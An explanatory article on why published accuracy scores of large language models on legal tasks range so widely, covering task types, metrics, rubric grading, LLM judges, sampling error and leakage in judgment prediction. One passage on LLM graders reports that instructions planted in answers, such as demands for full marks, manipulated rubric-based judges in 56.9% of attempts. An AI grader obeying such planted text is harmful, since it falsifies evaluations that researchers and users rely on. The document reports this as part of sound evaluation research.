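# Why the reported accuracy of large language models on legal tasks varies so widely

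## The legal tasks and the range of reported scores

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of the judges, lawyers and other judicial staff in a 2023 UNESCO survey had used ChatGPT or a similar tool at work, mostly to look up law and draft documents. How far they can rely on these tools depends on how often the models are right, and published accuracy scores on legal tasks range from below 20% to above 95%. A good part of this spread comes from differences between the tests, since the same model can score near both ends of that range.

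A developer trains a model by running it over a very large body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well which words come next. Some developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task, such as case descriptions paired with the charges on which courts convicted. Prompting does not change the parameters. The user writes an input, called the prompt, containing the question and any documents or instructions, and the model responds using the prompt and what it learned in training. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to divide legal AI systems into models with extra training on legal text and "frameworks" that apply an existing model to legal work through prompts, search tools and similar methods.

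An evaluation needs items (the questions or documents), a reference label for each item (the answer that counts as correct), a model, a prompt, and a metric that turns the comparison between the model's answers and the labels into a number. Manrique and colleagues' test of Colombian law has 1,042 items. Law students and the project's legal team created most of them, and expert reviewers checked them. Of these items, 305 are multiple-choice questions with four options and one right answer. All 15 models worked without internet access and received the same prompt, which gave them the role of an expert in Colombian law. The metric for the multiple-choice questions was accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly. "Score" is a broader term for any performance number. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 90.5%. Changing the items, the prompt or the metric would change that number,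 even for the same model.

### Four families of task

In judgment prediction, the model reads a description of a case and predicts the court's decision. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese criminal cases and requires the model to name the applicable law articles, the charge and the prison term from the facts. In one example, a defendant borrows the victim's phone and then runs off with it. Whether that is theft or fraud depends on what the victim intended in handing over the phone. The reference label comes from the court record.

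Classification means assigning a text to one or more fixed categories. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), an evaluation of open-source models for document review, pairs a contract with a statement about it, and the model has to answer "Entailment", "Contradiction" or "NotMentioned". For example, if the contract forbids all sharing of information and the statement is that the recipient may share it with its employees, the right answer is "Contradiction". *LAMUS* (2026) has models label single sentences from US court opinions as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. Multiple-choice exam questions are also classification tasks, because the model picks from a few given options.

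Extraction means finding and returning specific facts or passages from a document. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) used Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract the passage in criminal verdicts where the court describes what the defendant did.

In generation tasks, the model writes free text, such as an answer, a memo or a summary. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on open-ended questions of US law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions, along with reference answers that average 536 words. Two good answers to such a question can differ in nearly every sentence, so a person or another language model has to grade each one, often against a rubric, a list of criteria that experts draw up in advance.

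These families overlap. Judgment prediction is usually classification, with verdicts or charges as the categories, but it deserves separate treatment because the label is a real court's decision, and a case description written after that decision can give the outcome away. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks only into decision tasks, where the model chooses, ranks or predicts, and generation tasks. That is probably the most useful distinction for interpreting a score, because a program can check the answer to a decision task against the label, while someone has to decide what counts as correct before a generation task can be scored.

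### How researchers turn legal work into tasks

To test a model on legal work, researchers have to turn that work into tasks they can score, such as classification. In *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked at how researchers do this. They searched Scopus, a large database of peer-reviewed research, in May 2024 and February 2025 for work published since March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. The two searches returned 101 and 150 records, and 140 papers remained after they removed duplicates and applied their exclusion criteria. For each paper they recorded the area of law, the legal use, the tasks the model performed and the metrics, among other things.

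The papers covered 46 areas of law. Contract law was the most common specific area, at 10% of papers, followed by criminal law at 9.2%; another 10.7% did not focus on a particular area. With roughly three papers per area on average, a reader will often not find two evaluations of the same kind of law, let alone two that share a task and a metric.

Of the 24 papers on judgment prediction, 23 treated it as classification, typically a choice between guilty and not guilty, and only six asked the model for any reasoning. By contrast, most papers on legal question answering had the model write long answers, though nine used classification, in some cases with multiple-choice exam questions. "Legal question answering" in a title can therefore mean answering multiple-choice questions on a tax exam or writing a page of advice for a layperson, and the reader has to check the methods section to find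 out which.

Kelsall and colleagues object that classification oversimplifies the law. A model that must answer guilty or not guilty cannot mark a case as ambiguous, and only a minority of the studies offered an "unclear" option. The objection is fair, but the number of possible answers also affects what a score means. A coin toss gets half of an evenly split set of verdicts right, so 60% on such a set is a poor result. In Yang and colleagues' two test sets, which together cover 201 charges, guessing would get almost none right, and 60% would be a strong result.

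The review covered only English-language papers from one database, and it stops in early 2025. Several of the largest tests of 2026 require long pieces of legal writing, so the review's proportions may understate the share of current evaluation that tests generation.

### Nine scores that do not measure one thing

The table below compares nine scores from 2025 and 2026. Two of the sources are new. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests whether models can apply rules with nested exceptions. In the scenarios behind the table's first row, whether an applicant qualifies depends on flight hours, age and a medical certificate. Artificial Analysis (2026), an organisation that benchmarks AI models, ran its own version of Harvey LAB, a test from the legal software company Harvey. In Harvey LAB, the model reads the file of a client matter and produces the document that a law firm would deliver. According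 to *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026), the full test has 1,251 matters, with a median of 57 rubric criteria each.

| Year | Task | Model | Metric | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Classification: does the applicant qualify under the rules? | GPT-5.4 | Accuracy, 68 scenarios | 100% | *Confidently Wrong* |
| 2026 | Generation: documents for client matters | Claude Fable 5 | Share of rubric criteria met | 93.6% | Artificial Analysis |
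| 2025 | Extraction: the facts in criminal verdicts | Gemini Flash 2.0 | Share of returned passages that match human annotators' | 91.75% | *What Are the Facts?* |
| 2026 | Classification: multiple choice, Colombian law | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Accuracy | 90.5% | Manrique and colleagues |
| 2026 | Judgment prediction: the charge | Qwen3-8B with further training and search | Accuracy | 79.4% | Yang and colleagues |
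| 2026 | Generation: free-text answers, Colombian law | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average correctness grade, 0 to 1 | 0.447 | Manrique and colleagues |
| 2026 | Judgment prediction: the prison term | Qwen3-8B with further training and search | Accuracy | 22.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| 2026 | Generation: documents for client matters | Claude Fable 5 | Share of tasks with every criterion met | 14.2% | Artificial Analysis |
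| 2026 | Generation: US legal research, no search tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | Share of answers with every criterion met | 8.7% | Drozdov and colleagues |

The table ranks neither models nor tasks. Three models appear twice, once fairly high and once much lower. Claude Fable 5's scores of 93.6% and 14.2% come from the same task and differ only in how the results are counted. A document that meets 19 of 20 criteria adds a lot to the first score and nothing to the second.

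The two Colombian rows use different metrics. An accuracy of 90.5% means that about nine in ten answers were right. The 0.447 is an average of grades that language models gave for how well each answer agreed with an expert's reference answer. An answer can get a middling grade for being right but incomplete, so 0.447 does not mean that 55% of the answers were wrong. Yang and colleagues' two rows share a metric, a model and a set of cases, but differ in what the model has to predict. The right charge was far easier to predict than the court's sentence.

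The extraction row gives 91.75%, but *What Are the Facts?* also reports a figure of 98.75%. The higher figure is the share of test verdicts from which the model extracted any description, and the lower is the share of those descriptions that matched the human annotators' choice. Both are accurate. When a paper reports two numbers for what looks like one task, the lower one often uses a stricter definition of success, and that definition is worth checking before quoting either number.

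Even scores on benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable. Claude Fable 5 fully passed 14.2% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's July 2026 run of Harvey LAB. On 19 November, Vals AI (2026), another evaluation company, listed the newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 5.00% on its own version of the benchmark. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the newer model is worse, because the two companies run different versions of the test. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from its own later version aren't directly comparable with its July ones. On LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks in English, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* page lists the older model first out of 151, with 88.56%.

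### Comparisons within one study

Better evidence comes from a within-study comparison, in which one study changes a single factor and holds the rest fixed. Two results from the same paper don't always meet that standard. Manrique and colleagues' multiple-choice and free-text results cover the same models and country, but the questions and the metric both differ, so the gap between 0.905 and 0.447 doesn't measure how much the free-text format lowers a model's score. The models do rank in a similar order on both tests, with a correlation of 0.94 between the rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The multiple-choice test is therefore a decent guide to which model is better, though it doesn't reliably show how good any of them is.

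Scoring is the first factor to check in any reported figure, partly because it is the easiest to isolate. Drozdov and colleagues scored the same Claude Opus 4.8 answers in two ways and got 85.4% with partial credit and 42.9% when an answer had to meet every criterion. The next factors to check are the task and the input, meaning what the model had to produce and what material it had to work with. When the same researchers took away the model's search tools and had it answer in one go, its score under the stricter method fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, the figure in the table's last row.

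The effects of law and language on accuracy are harder to isolate, because testing a model on another country's law requires different questions. Comparisons between areas of law within a country have the same problem. The 15 models in the Colombian study averaged 0.81 on labour law and 0.71 on procedural law, but the gap may reflect the law itself or just the questions people wrote for each area.

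Changing the prompt can have unexpected effects on accuracy. In *Confidently Wrong*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% on 68 scenarios that GPT-5.4 got entirely right. The researchers then used a more careful prompt to warn Claude about chains of exceptions and tell it to evaluate each exemption independently. Its accuracy dropped to 64.7% because it began to find exemptions where none applied.

Scores also depend on a model's training and the date of the test. Yang and colleagues' base model, with search tools but no extra training, named the right charge in 58.2% of cases. A standard round of fine-tuning on successful examples raised this to 76.6%. About six weeks after the first test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.5% on those 68 scenarios with the original prompt, nine points higher than before, although its developer had announced no new version. A paper that names the model but not the month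 of the test therefore omits a detail that can affect the score.

A within-study comparison may measure an effect that is specific to the model tested. The careful prompt that lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 25 points made GPT-5.4 miss only one more scenario out of 68. An effect found in one model on one set of items is a reason to look for it elsewhere, but its size shouldn't be generalized until the effect has been replicated.

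## How the scoring rule changes the number

Kelsall and colleagues reviewed 140 papers and found 64 metrics, most of which appeared in only one paper. The four most common were classification metrics. F1 appeared in 41% of papers, and recall, accuracy and precision each appeared in 30% to 32%.

### Accuracy, F1 and the majority-class baseline

Suppose a court dismissed 85 of 100 appeals and allowed 15, and a model has to pick out the allowed ones. True positives (TP) are allowed appeals that the model labels "allowed", and false positives (FP) are dismissed appeals that it labels "allowed". False negatives (FN) are allowed appeals that it labels "dismissed", and true negatives (TN) are dismissed appeals that it labels "dismissed". The standard metrics are ratios of these counts:

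$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + FN + TN}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the model's "allowed" labels that are right. Recall is the share of the allowed appeals that the model labels "allowed". F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. For example, a precision of 100% and a recall of 10% give an F1 of 18%.

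Precision, recall and F1 all change if "dismissed" counts as the positive category instead. To get one figure for the whole test, researchers can average over the $K$ categories:

$$\text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} F1_c \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \text{recall}_c$$

Both averages give the 15 allowed appeals as much weight as the 85 dismissed ones. The table shows the metrics for a program that always answers "dismissed" and for a model that correctly labels 9 of the 15 allowed appeals but mislabels 12 of the 85 dismissed ones.

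| Metric | Always "dismissed" | Model that finds 9 of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 82% |
| F1 for "dismissed" | 92% | 89% |
| F1 for "allowed" | 0% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 46% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 73% |

If 85 of 100 appeals were dismissed, a program that always answers "dismissed" has an accuracy of 85%, which can be higher than that of a model that finds most of the allowed appeals. This 85% is the majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer, so an accuracy of 87% on these appeals would be only two points better. The program's precision on "dismissed" is 85/100 and its recall is 85/85, so its F1 for that category is 0.92. It never answers "allowed", so its F1 for that category is 0, and its average F1 across the two categories is 0.46.

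Real legal test sets can be more lopsided. One task in *LegalBench* (2023) sorts clauses from online terms of service into nine categories, such as arbitration or choice of law, and 3,454 of the 3,813 test items belong to the category "Other". Always answering "Other" gives an accuracy of 90.6%, but a macro-F1 and a balanced accuracy of about 11%. An accuracy figure is close to useless unless the paper also reports this baseline or the number of items per category, from which the reader can calculate it.

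"F1" on its own is ambiguous too. Micro-F1, unlike macro-F1, pools the counts from all categories before applying the formula. When every item has exactly one label, each mistake is a false positive for one category and a false negative for another, so micro-F1 equals accuracy. The program that always answers "dismissed" therefore has an F1 of 92%, 85%, 46% or 0%, depending on which version a paper reports. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, the English-language benchmark LexGLUE reports both micro-F1 and macro-F1, which lets readers see the gap.

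Macro-F1 is sensitive to results in small categories. The smallest category in the terms-of-service task has 15 items but makes up a ninth of the average, and finding one more or one fewer clause changes recall for that category by almost seven points. For a lawyer who needs every arbitration clause found, recall for those clauses is also more useful than any average.

Numerical answers need a different metric. If the court imposed 12 months in prison, exact accuracy counts predictions of 13 months and ten years as equally wrong. Mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual numbers, avoids this, though a few very wrong predictions can dominate it.

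### Turning free text into a label

All these formulas assume that the model returns a label, but a language model writes text. Someone has to convert "the appeal should fail" into "dismissed" before a program can count it. Kelsall and colleagues found that most studies do this with fixed rules, such as looking for an exact string. A change in phrasing can then change the score even if the legal answer stays the same.

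*The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the scoring rule affects accuracy. It tested eight small open models on 8,920 factual questions about cases and legislation, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a given case. The models were told to answer "I don't know" if they could not answer correctly. Their answers were then scored under three rules. Exact matching requires the answer to be identical to the reference label, such as "United States of America". Alias matching also accepts listed alternatives, such as "U.S.A.". Fuzzy matching accepts any answer that contains the label or one of its aliases. The table shows three of the models, two of which had five solved examples in the prompt.

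| Model | Solved examples | Precision, exact | Precision, alias | Precision, fuzzy | Correct out of all questions, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM | 5 | 35.6% | 73.2% | 81.2% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 8.1% | 11.1% | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| Phi-3 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 62.8% | 61.4% |

SaulLM's precision more than doubles when the same answers are scored by fuzzy matching instead of exact matching. Phi-3's precision rises from almost zero to 62.8%, because exact matching rejects a correct answer inside a full sentence. The ranking also changes. Among the eight models given solved examples, Mistral-7B comes last under exact matching and third under fuzzy matching.

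Fuzzy matching has the opposite problem: it can count wrong answers as correct. Asked which jurisdiction the case *Rummel v. Estelle* belongs to, a model might answer that it applies to the state of Louisiana, United States. That is false, but it contains the correct label, "United States". El Hamdani and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and added rules to catch them, so their fuzzy-match scores are probably more accurate than their exact-match scores. Papers that use fuzzy matching without such a check may overstate their models' scores.

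The scoring rule can also make a model's legal knowledge appear to improve when it hasn't. With five solved examples in the prompt, Phi-3's precision rises from 0.1% to 34.4% under exact matching but barely changes under fuzzy matching, from 62.8% to 62.6%. Phi-3 mostly learned the expected format from the examples.

"Precision" in this study means the share of answered questions that the model got right, so declined questions are not counted. SaulLM declined 39.8% of the questions, so its 81.2% precision means it correctly answered only 48.9% of all questions. SaulLM is Mistral-7B with further training on legal documents. It scores 18 points higher than Mistral-7B on answered questions but about 10 points lower on all questions, so whether the training helped depends on which questions are counted. A user who would be badly hurt by a wrong answer may well prefer SaulLM. Still, a paper that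 lets models decline questions has to report how often they did.

### Comparing wording with a reference text

For longer answers, such as a predicted ruling or a summary, many researchers have measured how much of the wording overlaps with a reference text. ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, counts how many of the reference text's words (ROUGE-1) or pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) also occur in the model's text. BLEU, a metric for translations, measures what share of the model's word sequences, usually one to four words long, occur in the reference. It also lowers the score of texts that are too short.

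Suppose the reference ruling is "The court orders the defendant to pay the plaintiff 50,000 riyals." A model that writes "The court orders the plaintiff to pay the defendant 50,000 riyals" gets the outcome backwards, but it uses the same 11 words, so it scores 100% on ROUGE-1. It also scores 80% on ROUGE-2. A model that writes "The claim succeeds and the full sum is due" gets the outcome right but scores 18% on ROUGE-1, because the only word it shares with the reference is "the", which it uses twice.

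Kelsall and colleagues describe a study in which Ammar and colleagues (2024) had models predict the decisions of Saudi commercial courts, using a dataset of 10,813 Arabic cases, and scored the predictions with BLEU, ROUGE and human grading. Predictions that matched the court's decision in different words got low overlap scores but good grades from people. Arabic makes the problem worse because writers attach articles, some prepositions and pronouns to the word itself, so a program looking for identical words misses many matches. Even so, 23% of the judgment-prediction studies in Kelsall and colleagues' review used BLEU or ROUGE.

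The absolute scores from overlap metrics mean little, and the evidence that these metrics can rank models is also poor. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) brings together research on how people and programs grade legal writing. On legal summaries, ROUGE correlated with experts' scores at only .13 to .21, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words instead of their spelling, at .07. In a test of case-law analyses, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations. On German court press releases, experts gave very different rankings to systems with nearly identical ROUGE scores.

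Later work on Arabic rulings has partly moved away from BLEU and ROUGE. *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?* (Kmainasi, 2025) still used both on Saudi commercial judgments, but added a language model's ratings of qualities such as coherence and clarity. *ALARB* (2025), an Arabic benchmark, sorts predicted verdicts into correct, partially correct and incorrect. The result is much easier to interpret, as long as the reader knows whether the reported accuracy includes partially correct verdicts.

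### Rubrics and the arithmetic of all-pass

A grader with a rubric checks an answer's content instead of its wording. In the legal research test by Drozdov and colleagues, questions have a median of nine yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and at least one weight-3 criterion per question covers the central legal conclusion. The weighted pass score gives partial credit, measured as the share of the available weight that an answer earns, while all-pass requires an answer to meet every criterion.

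If an answer meets each of $n$ criteria independently with probability $p$, it meets them all with probability $p^n$. With nine criteria and a 90% chance on each, that is $0.9^9$, or about 39%. The table compares nine criteria with 57, the median in Harvey LAB.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | All-pass, 9 criteria | All-pass, 57 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 63% | 5% |
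| 99% | 91% | 56% |

Actual all-pass scores are higher than this formula predicts because criteria aren't independent. A model that misreads a question tends to miss several criteria at once, and one that understands it may meet them all. With nine independent criteria, Claude Opus 4.8's weighted pass of 85.4% would give an all-pass score of about 24%, but its actual score was 42.9%. Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria on Harvey LAB, which would give an all-pass score of about 2% with 57 independent criteria, but its actual score was 14.2%. These comparisons are rough because rubrics differ in length and criteria in weight, but the tendency to meet or miss criteria together is clearly strong.

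An all-pass score, which counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, depends on how finely the rubric is divided. Splitting one criterion into three usually lowers the score even if the answers don't change. All-pass scores are therefore a poor guide to which of two tests is harder when their rubrics differ greatly in length.

The all-pass failures that Drozdov and colleagues reported were mostly not trivial, though all-pass would be pedantic with a rubric full of trivia. About 41% of the failures involved at least one missed criterion of the highest weight. In a further 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed because a cited link was invalid or didn't lead to the authority named. Weighted pass can make such answers look nearly finished. All-pass is more useful to someone who wants to rely on an answer as it stands, and weighted pass to someone who will check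 and complete it. A paper can report both with almost no extra work.

### How far human graders agree

Someone still has to decide whether an answer meets a criterion, and legal experts disagree more than a single score suggests. Nagl cites an experiment from 1968 in which 17 law professors in the United States each marked one set of essays, with no guide to how many points an answer deserved. The grades from any one of them had a reliability of .58, meaning that roughly 58% of the variation in grades came from real differences between the essays. The average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of .96.

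The two figures are consistent with each other. If one grader has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ similar graders has

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = .58$, this gives .96 for 17 graders and .81 for three, because individual quirks cancel out in the average. So the meaning of a paper's claim that a model grades "as well as humans" depends heavily on whether the model is compared with one person or with a panel.

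In a German study that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam, with the model solution but no point scheme. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on a scale from 0 to 18. A scheme that allots points to each step can reduce this spread. In another German mock exam, the spread was 2.94 points among graders with such a scheme and 5.25 among graders without one.

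Experts disagree about contracts as well as essays. In *Conceptual Questions in Developing Expert-Annotated Data*, Ma, Waldon and Nyarko (2023) had experienced lawyers mark conflicting clauses in individually drafted contracts. The lawyers identified 43 conflicts, and according to Kelsall and colleagues, only two participants had similar annotations. The pilot was small, and standard-form contracts might produce more agreement. But most of these lawyers would have scored poorly on a test that used any one of their colleagues' annotations as the reference labels.

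*AGB-DE* (2024), a collection of clauses from German consumer contracts, gives a more specific reason for such disagreement. Two experts first assessed a small sample of clauses as valid or potentially void. They disagreed only about how to interpret a statute or court ruling, never about what a clause meant. For example, German law voids clauses with unreasonably long payment deadlines, and lawyers can differ on how long is unreasonable. Only one annotator then labelled each clause in the full collection, but data collection and annotation still cost about €110,000, which helps explain why second opinions are rare.

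A high score is less informative when each question has been labeled by only one expert. If a second, equally qualified expert would reverse 10% of the labels on a test with two possible answers per question, that expert would score 90%. A model that scores 97% on the same test has probably picked up the first expert's habits, so its higher score doesn't show that it knows the law better than the second expert.

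### Language models as graders

Expert grading is slow, so many recent tests of legal writing use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Nagl's main finding is that judges agree better with human graders when they have a rubric for the particular task. In one study, a judge scored answers for general correctness without such a rubric, and its scores correlated with those of legal experts at only .02 to .08. In a study of German exams, giving GPT-5 the sample solution and the grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders from .31 to .60 in criminal law and from .58 to .91 in public law, where 1 is full agreement. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so a judge that works well in one version needs to be tested again in the next.

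A rubric doesn't prevent serious grading mistakes either. Researchers in Poland had models write judgments for the qualifying exam of the public-procurement appeals board. The exam committee failed three of the judgments, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An LLM judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same three 85 to 90 points. LLM judges can also be manipulated. Instructions planted in the answer, such as a demand for full marks, succeeded in 56.9% of attempts on average across several rubric-based graders.

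Researchers who validate a judge usually report its agreement with human graders, often as Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three candidate judges grade the same 341 rubric items. The judge they chose, GPT-5.4, agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4% of items. Both the judge and the attorney majority passed about two thirds of the items, so they would agree on about 56% by chance, which gives a kappa of .715. The attorneys agreed with each other less often, at 83.4%, with a kappa of .644.

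Nagl objects that this comparison, which makes the judge look better than an attorney, isn't like for like, and some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose four graders each get 90% of yes-or-no items right, independently of the others. Any two of them agree on 82% of items, but any one of them agrees with the majority of the other three on about 88%, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than an individual. The gap between 83.4% and 87.4% is therefore about what one would expect from a judge no better than a single attorney, though that may be good enough for scoring a benchmark.

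Correlation can also hide a consistent error. If a judge gives every script exactly three points too many, its grades correlate perfectly with the correct ones. The models are still ranked correctly, but every absolute score is wrong, and answers that should fail may pass. A validation that reports only a correlation therefore supports claims about which model is better, but it is weak evidence that a model reaches a given standard.

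### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels and a perfect grader, a score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the usual 95% interval is about two standard errors (1.96, more exactly) either side. For 60% on 100 questions, the standard error is 4.9 points, so the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many questions.

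On Drozdov and colleagues' 413 questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 42.9% and GPT-5.5, in second place, scored 40.0%, each with a standard error of 2.4 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points, more than the 2.9-point gap. Since both answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison can be more precise and is the right one to report. Lead changes of this size are often noise. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for such calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

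On small tests the usual formula breaks down. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that with fewer than a few hundred items, its intervals contain the true value less often than they should. The extreme case is a perfect score. GPT-5.4 got all 68 scenarios right in *Confidently Wrong*, and for $p = 1$ the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if 68 questions had settled the matter. The Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025) uses for its error bars, avoids this:

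$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval, 68 out of 68 gives a range from about 95% to 100%.

Both formulas treat the questions as independent. Three hundred questions about ten contracts carry less information than 300 questions about 300 contracts, because a model that misreads one contract may get all 30 questions about it wrong. Researchers can correct for this by calculating standard errors over contracts instead of questions. Neither formula accounts for mistakes in the labels or variation between repeated runs of the same model.

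### What a paper has to report

A reader can interpret a score only if the paper gives enough detail to reconstruct how the authors arrived at it. For a legal test, that means at least:

- the number of items, and for classification the number in each category
- the exact metric, including which kind of F1 and which category counts as positive
- the rule for turning text into labels, and what happened to answers that fit no label or that the model declined to give
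- who wrote the reference labels, how many people labelled each item, and how often they agreed
- for rubrics, the number of criteria, their weights, and both the all-pass and the partial-credit score
- for an LLM judge, the model and version, its prompt, and its agreement with human graders on the same kind of answer
- an error bar, with a statement of what it covers.

*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist under which researchers should state which sources of variation an error bar captures, how they calculated it, and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error. On 100 questions scored right or wrong, the standard error of the accuracy is a tenth of the standard deviation of the question scores, so confusing the two changes the apparent uncertainty tenfold.

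When a paper leaves some of this out, readers can still check the headline accuracy by multiplying it by the number of items. The result should be very close to a whole number. On 68 scenarios, 61 right answers give 89.7% and 62 give 91.2%, with no possible score in between. A reported accuracy of 90.5% would therefore have to come from dropping some items, averaging several runs or giving partial credit, and the methods section should include the reason.

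## Predicting judgments: what the model was shown

A model that reads about a case before the court decides it has a much harder task than one that reads the court's own account afterwards, but researchers call both "judgment prediction". Published tests use three setups:

- In forecasting, the model sees only material that existed before the decision, such as the complaint or the parties' filings.
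- In retrospective classification, it sees a description that the court wrote after deciding, usually the facts section of the judgment without the ruling.
- In outcome identification, the text still states or plainly implies the result, and the model only has to find it.

Only forecasting helps someone decide whether to sue or settle. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers and found that only about 7% really predicted court decisions. The main reason is that courts publish judgments but rarely claim forms or case files. A judge who has found a dismissal unfair will tend to select and arrange the facts in the judgment to support that finding, and a model can learn to recognise the arrangement. This is a form of leakage, meaning that the input contains information that reveals the outcome and would not exist when a real prediction is made.

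Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2023) make a similar criticism in *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications*. They write that the vast majority of papers claiming to predict judgments don't attempt that task, and that many of them "predict" the verdict from text that includes it. Other researchers remove the verdict and keep only the facts, but it is harder to determine how much about the verdict can still be inferred from the remaining text.

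Outcome identification is the easiest setup to detect, because a program with no language model can do it. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, tested nine models on documents from European court registries. One task, which isn't judgment prediction but shows the same problem, was to say whether a Dutch document was a court ruling or an advisory opinion. A simple keyword search got 96% right, because the documents usually print the answer near the top. The majority-class baseline was 50%. When Ovcharov masked the giveaway words, the accuracy of Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 0.1 percentage points, probably because the name of the office that issues the opinions was still in the text. A near-perfect score on court documents is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports a keyword baseline and a test with the giveaway words masked.

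### The same cases before and after judgment

The European Court of Human Rights publishes documents about many cases years before it decides them, which makes a direct comparison possible. When the Court asks a government to respond to a complaint, it issues a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, with questions for the government. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) trained models on these early documents and separate models of the same kinds on the facts sections of the final judgments in the same cases.

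Each of the three models predicted whether the Court had found at least one human rights violation. One was a linear classifier that used short word sequences. The other two were versions of BERT, a kind of language model that is older and much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. The table shows the range of their macro-F1 scores.

| Year of judgment | Early documents (forecasting) | Facts from the final judgment |
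|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.58–0.66 | 0.75–0.82 |
| 2017 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.78–0.84 |
| 2018 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.78–0.86 |
| 2019 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.79–0.92 |
| 2020 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.56–0.62 |

From 2016 to 2019, every model scored 11 to 30 points higher when given the facts from the final judgment. The forecasts were 61% to 67% accurate in 2019, when always answering "violation" would have been 58% accurate. In 2020 they were 60% to 65% accurate, below the 67% from always answering "violation".

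The gap doesn't measure leakage alone, though. The early document gives only the applicant's side, while the final judgment also draws on the government's reply and the Court's own investigation, so models that read the early document lacked legitimate information as well as hindsight. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the linear classifier still scored 0.83 for 2019 when the researchers trimmed the final facts to about the length of the early documents.

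For 2020, performance on the final judgments fell sharply and the gap disappeared. Medvedeva and colleagues found no explanation in the cases' length, vocabulary or mix of countries. Forecasting was harder in four of the five years, but subtracting a fixed number of points from every retrospective score would be a mistake.

Even these forecasts cover a selected group of cases. The Court sends only about 15% to 20% of applications to the government, and it rejects most of the rest at an early stage. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presented a public website that makes forecasts from the same early documents, with an accuracy of around 70%. A person who has just filed an application can't assume a 70% chance of a correct forecast, because the document the system needs may never exist.

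Very high human accuracy on a prediction task is another sign of hindsight in the input. Malik and colleagues (2021), in *ILDC for CJPE*, collected about 35,000 cases from India's Supreme Court and cut the final decision from each text, but left in much of the court's discussion. When predicting which of two outcomes the court reached, their best model was 78% accurate, and legal experts who read the cases were 94% accurate. Lawyers can't normally forecast contested appeals that well, so the texts probably still contained a good deal of information about the result.

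### How many outcomes there are

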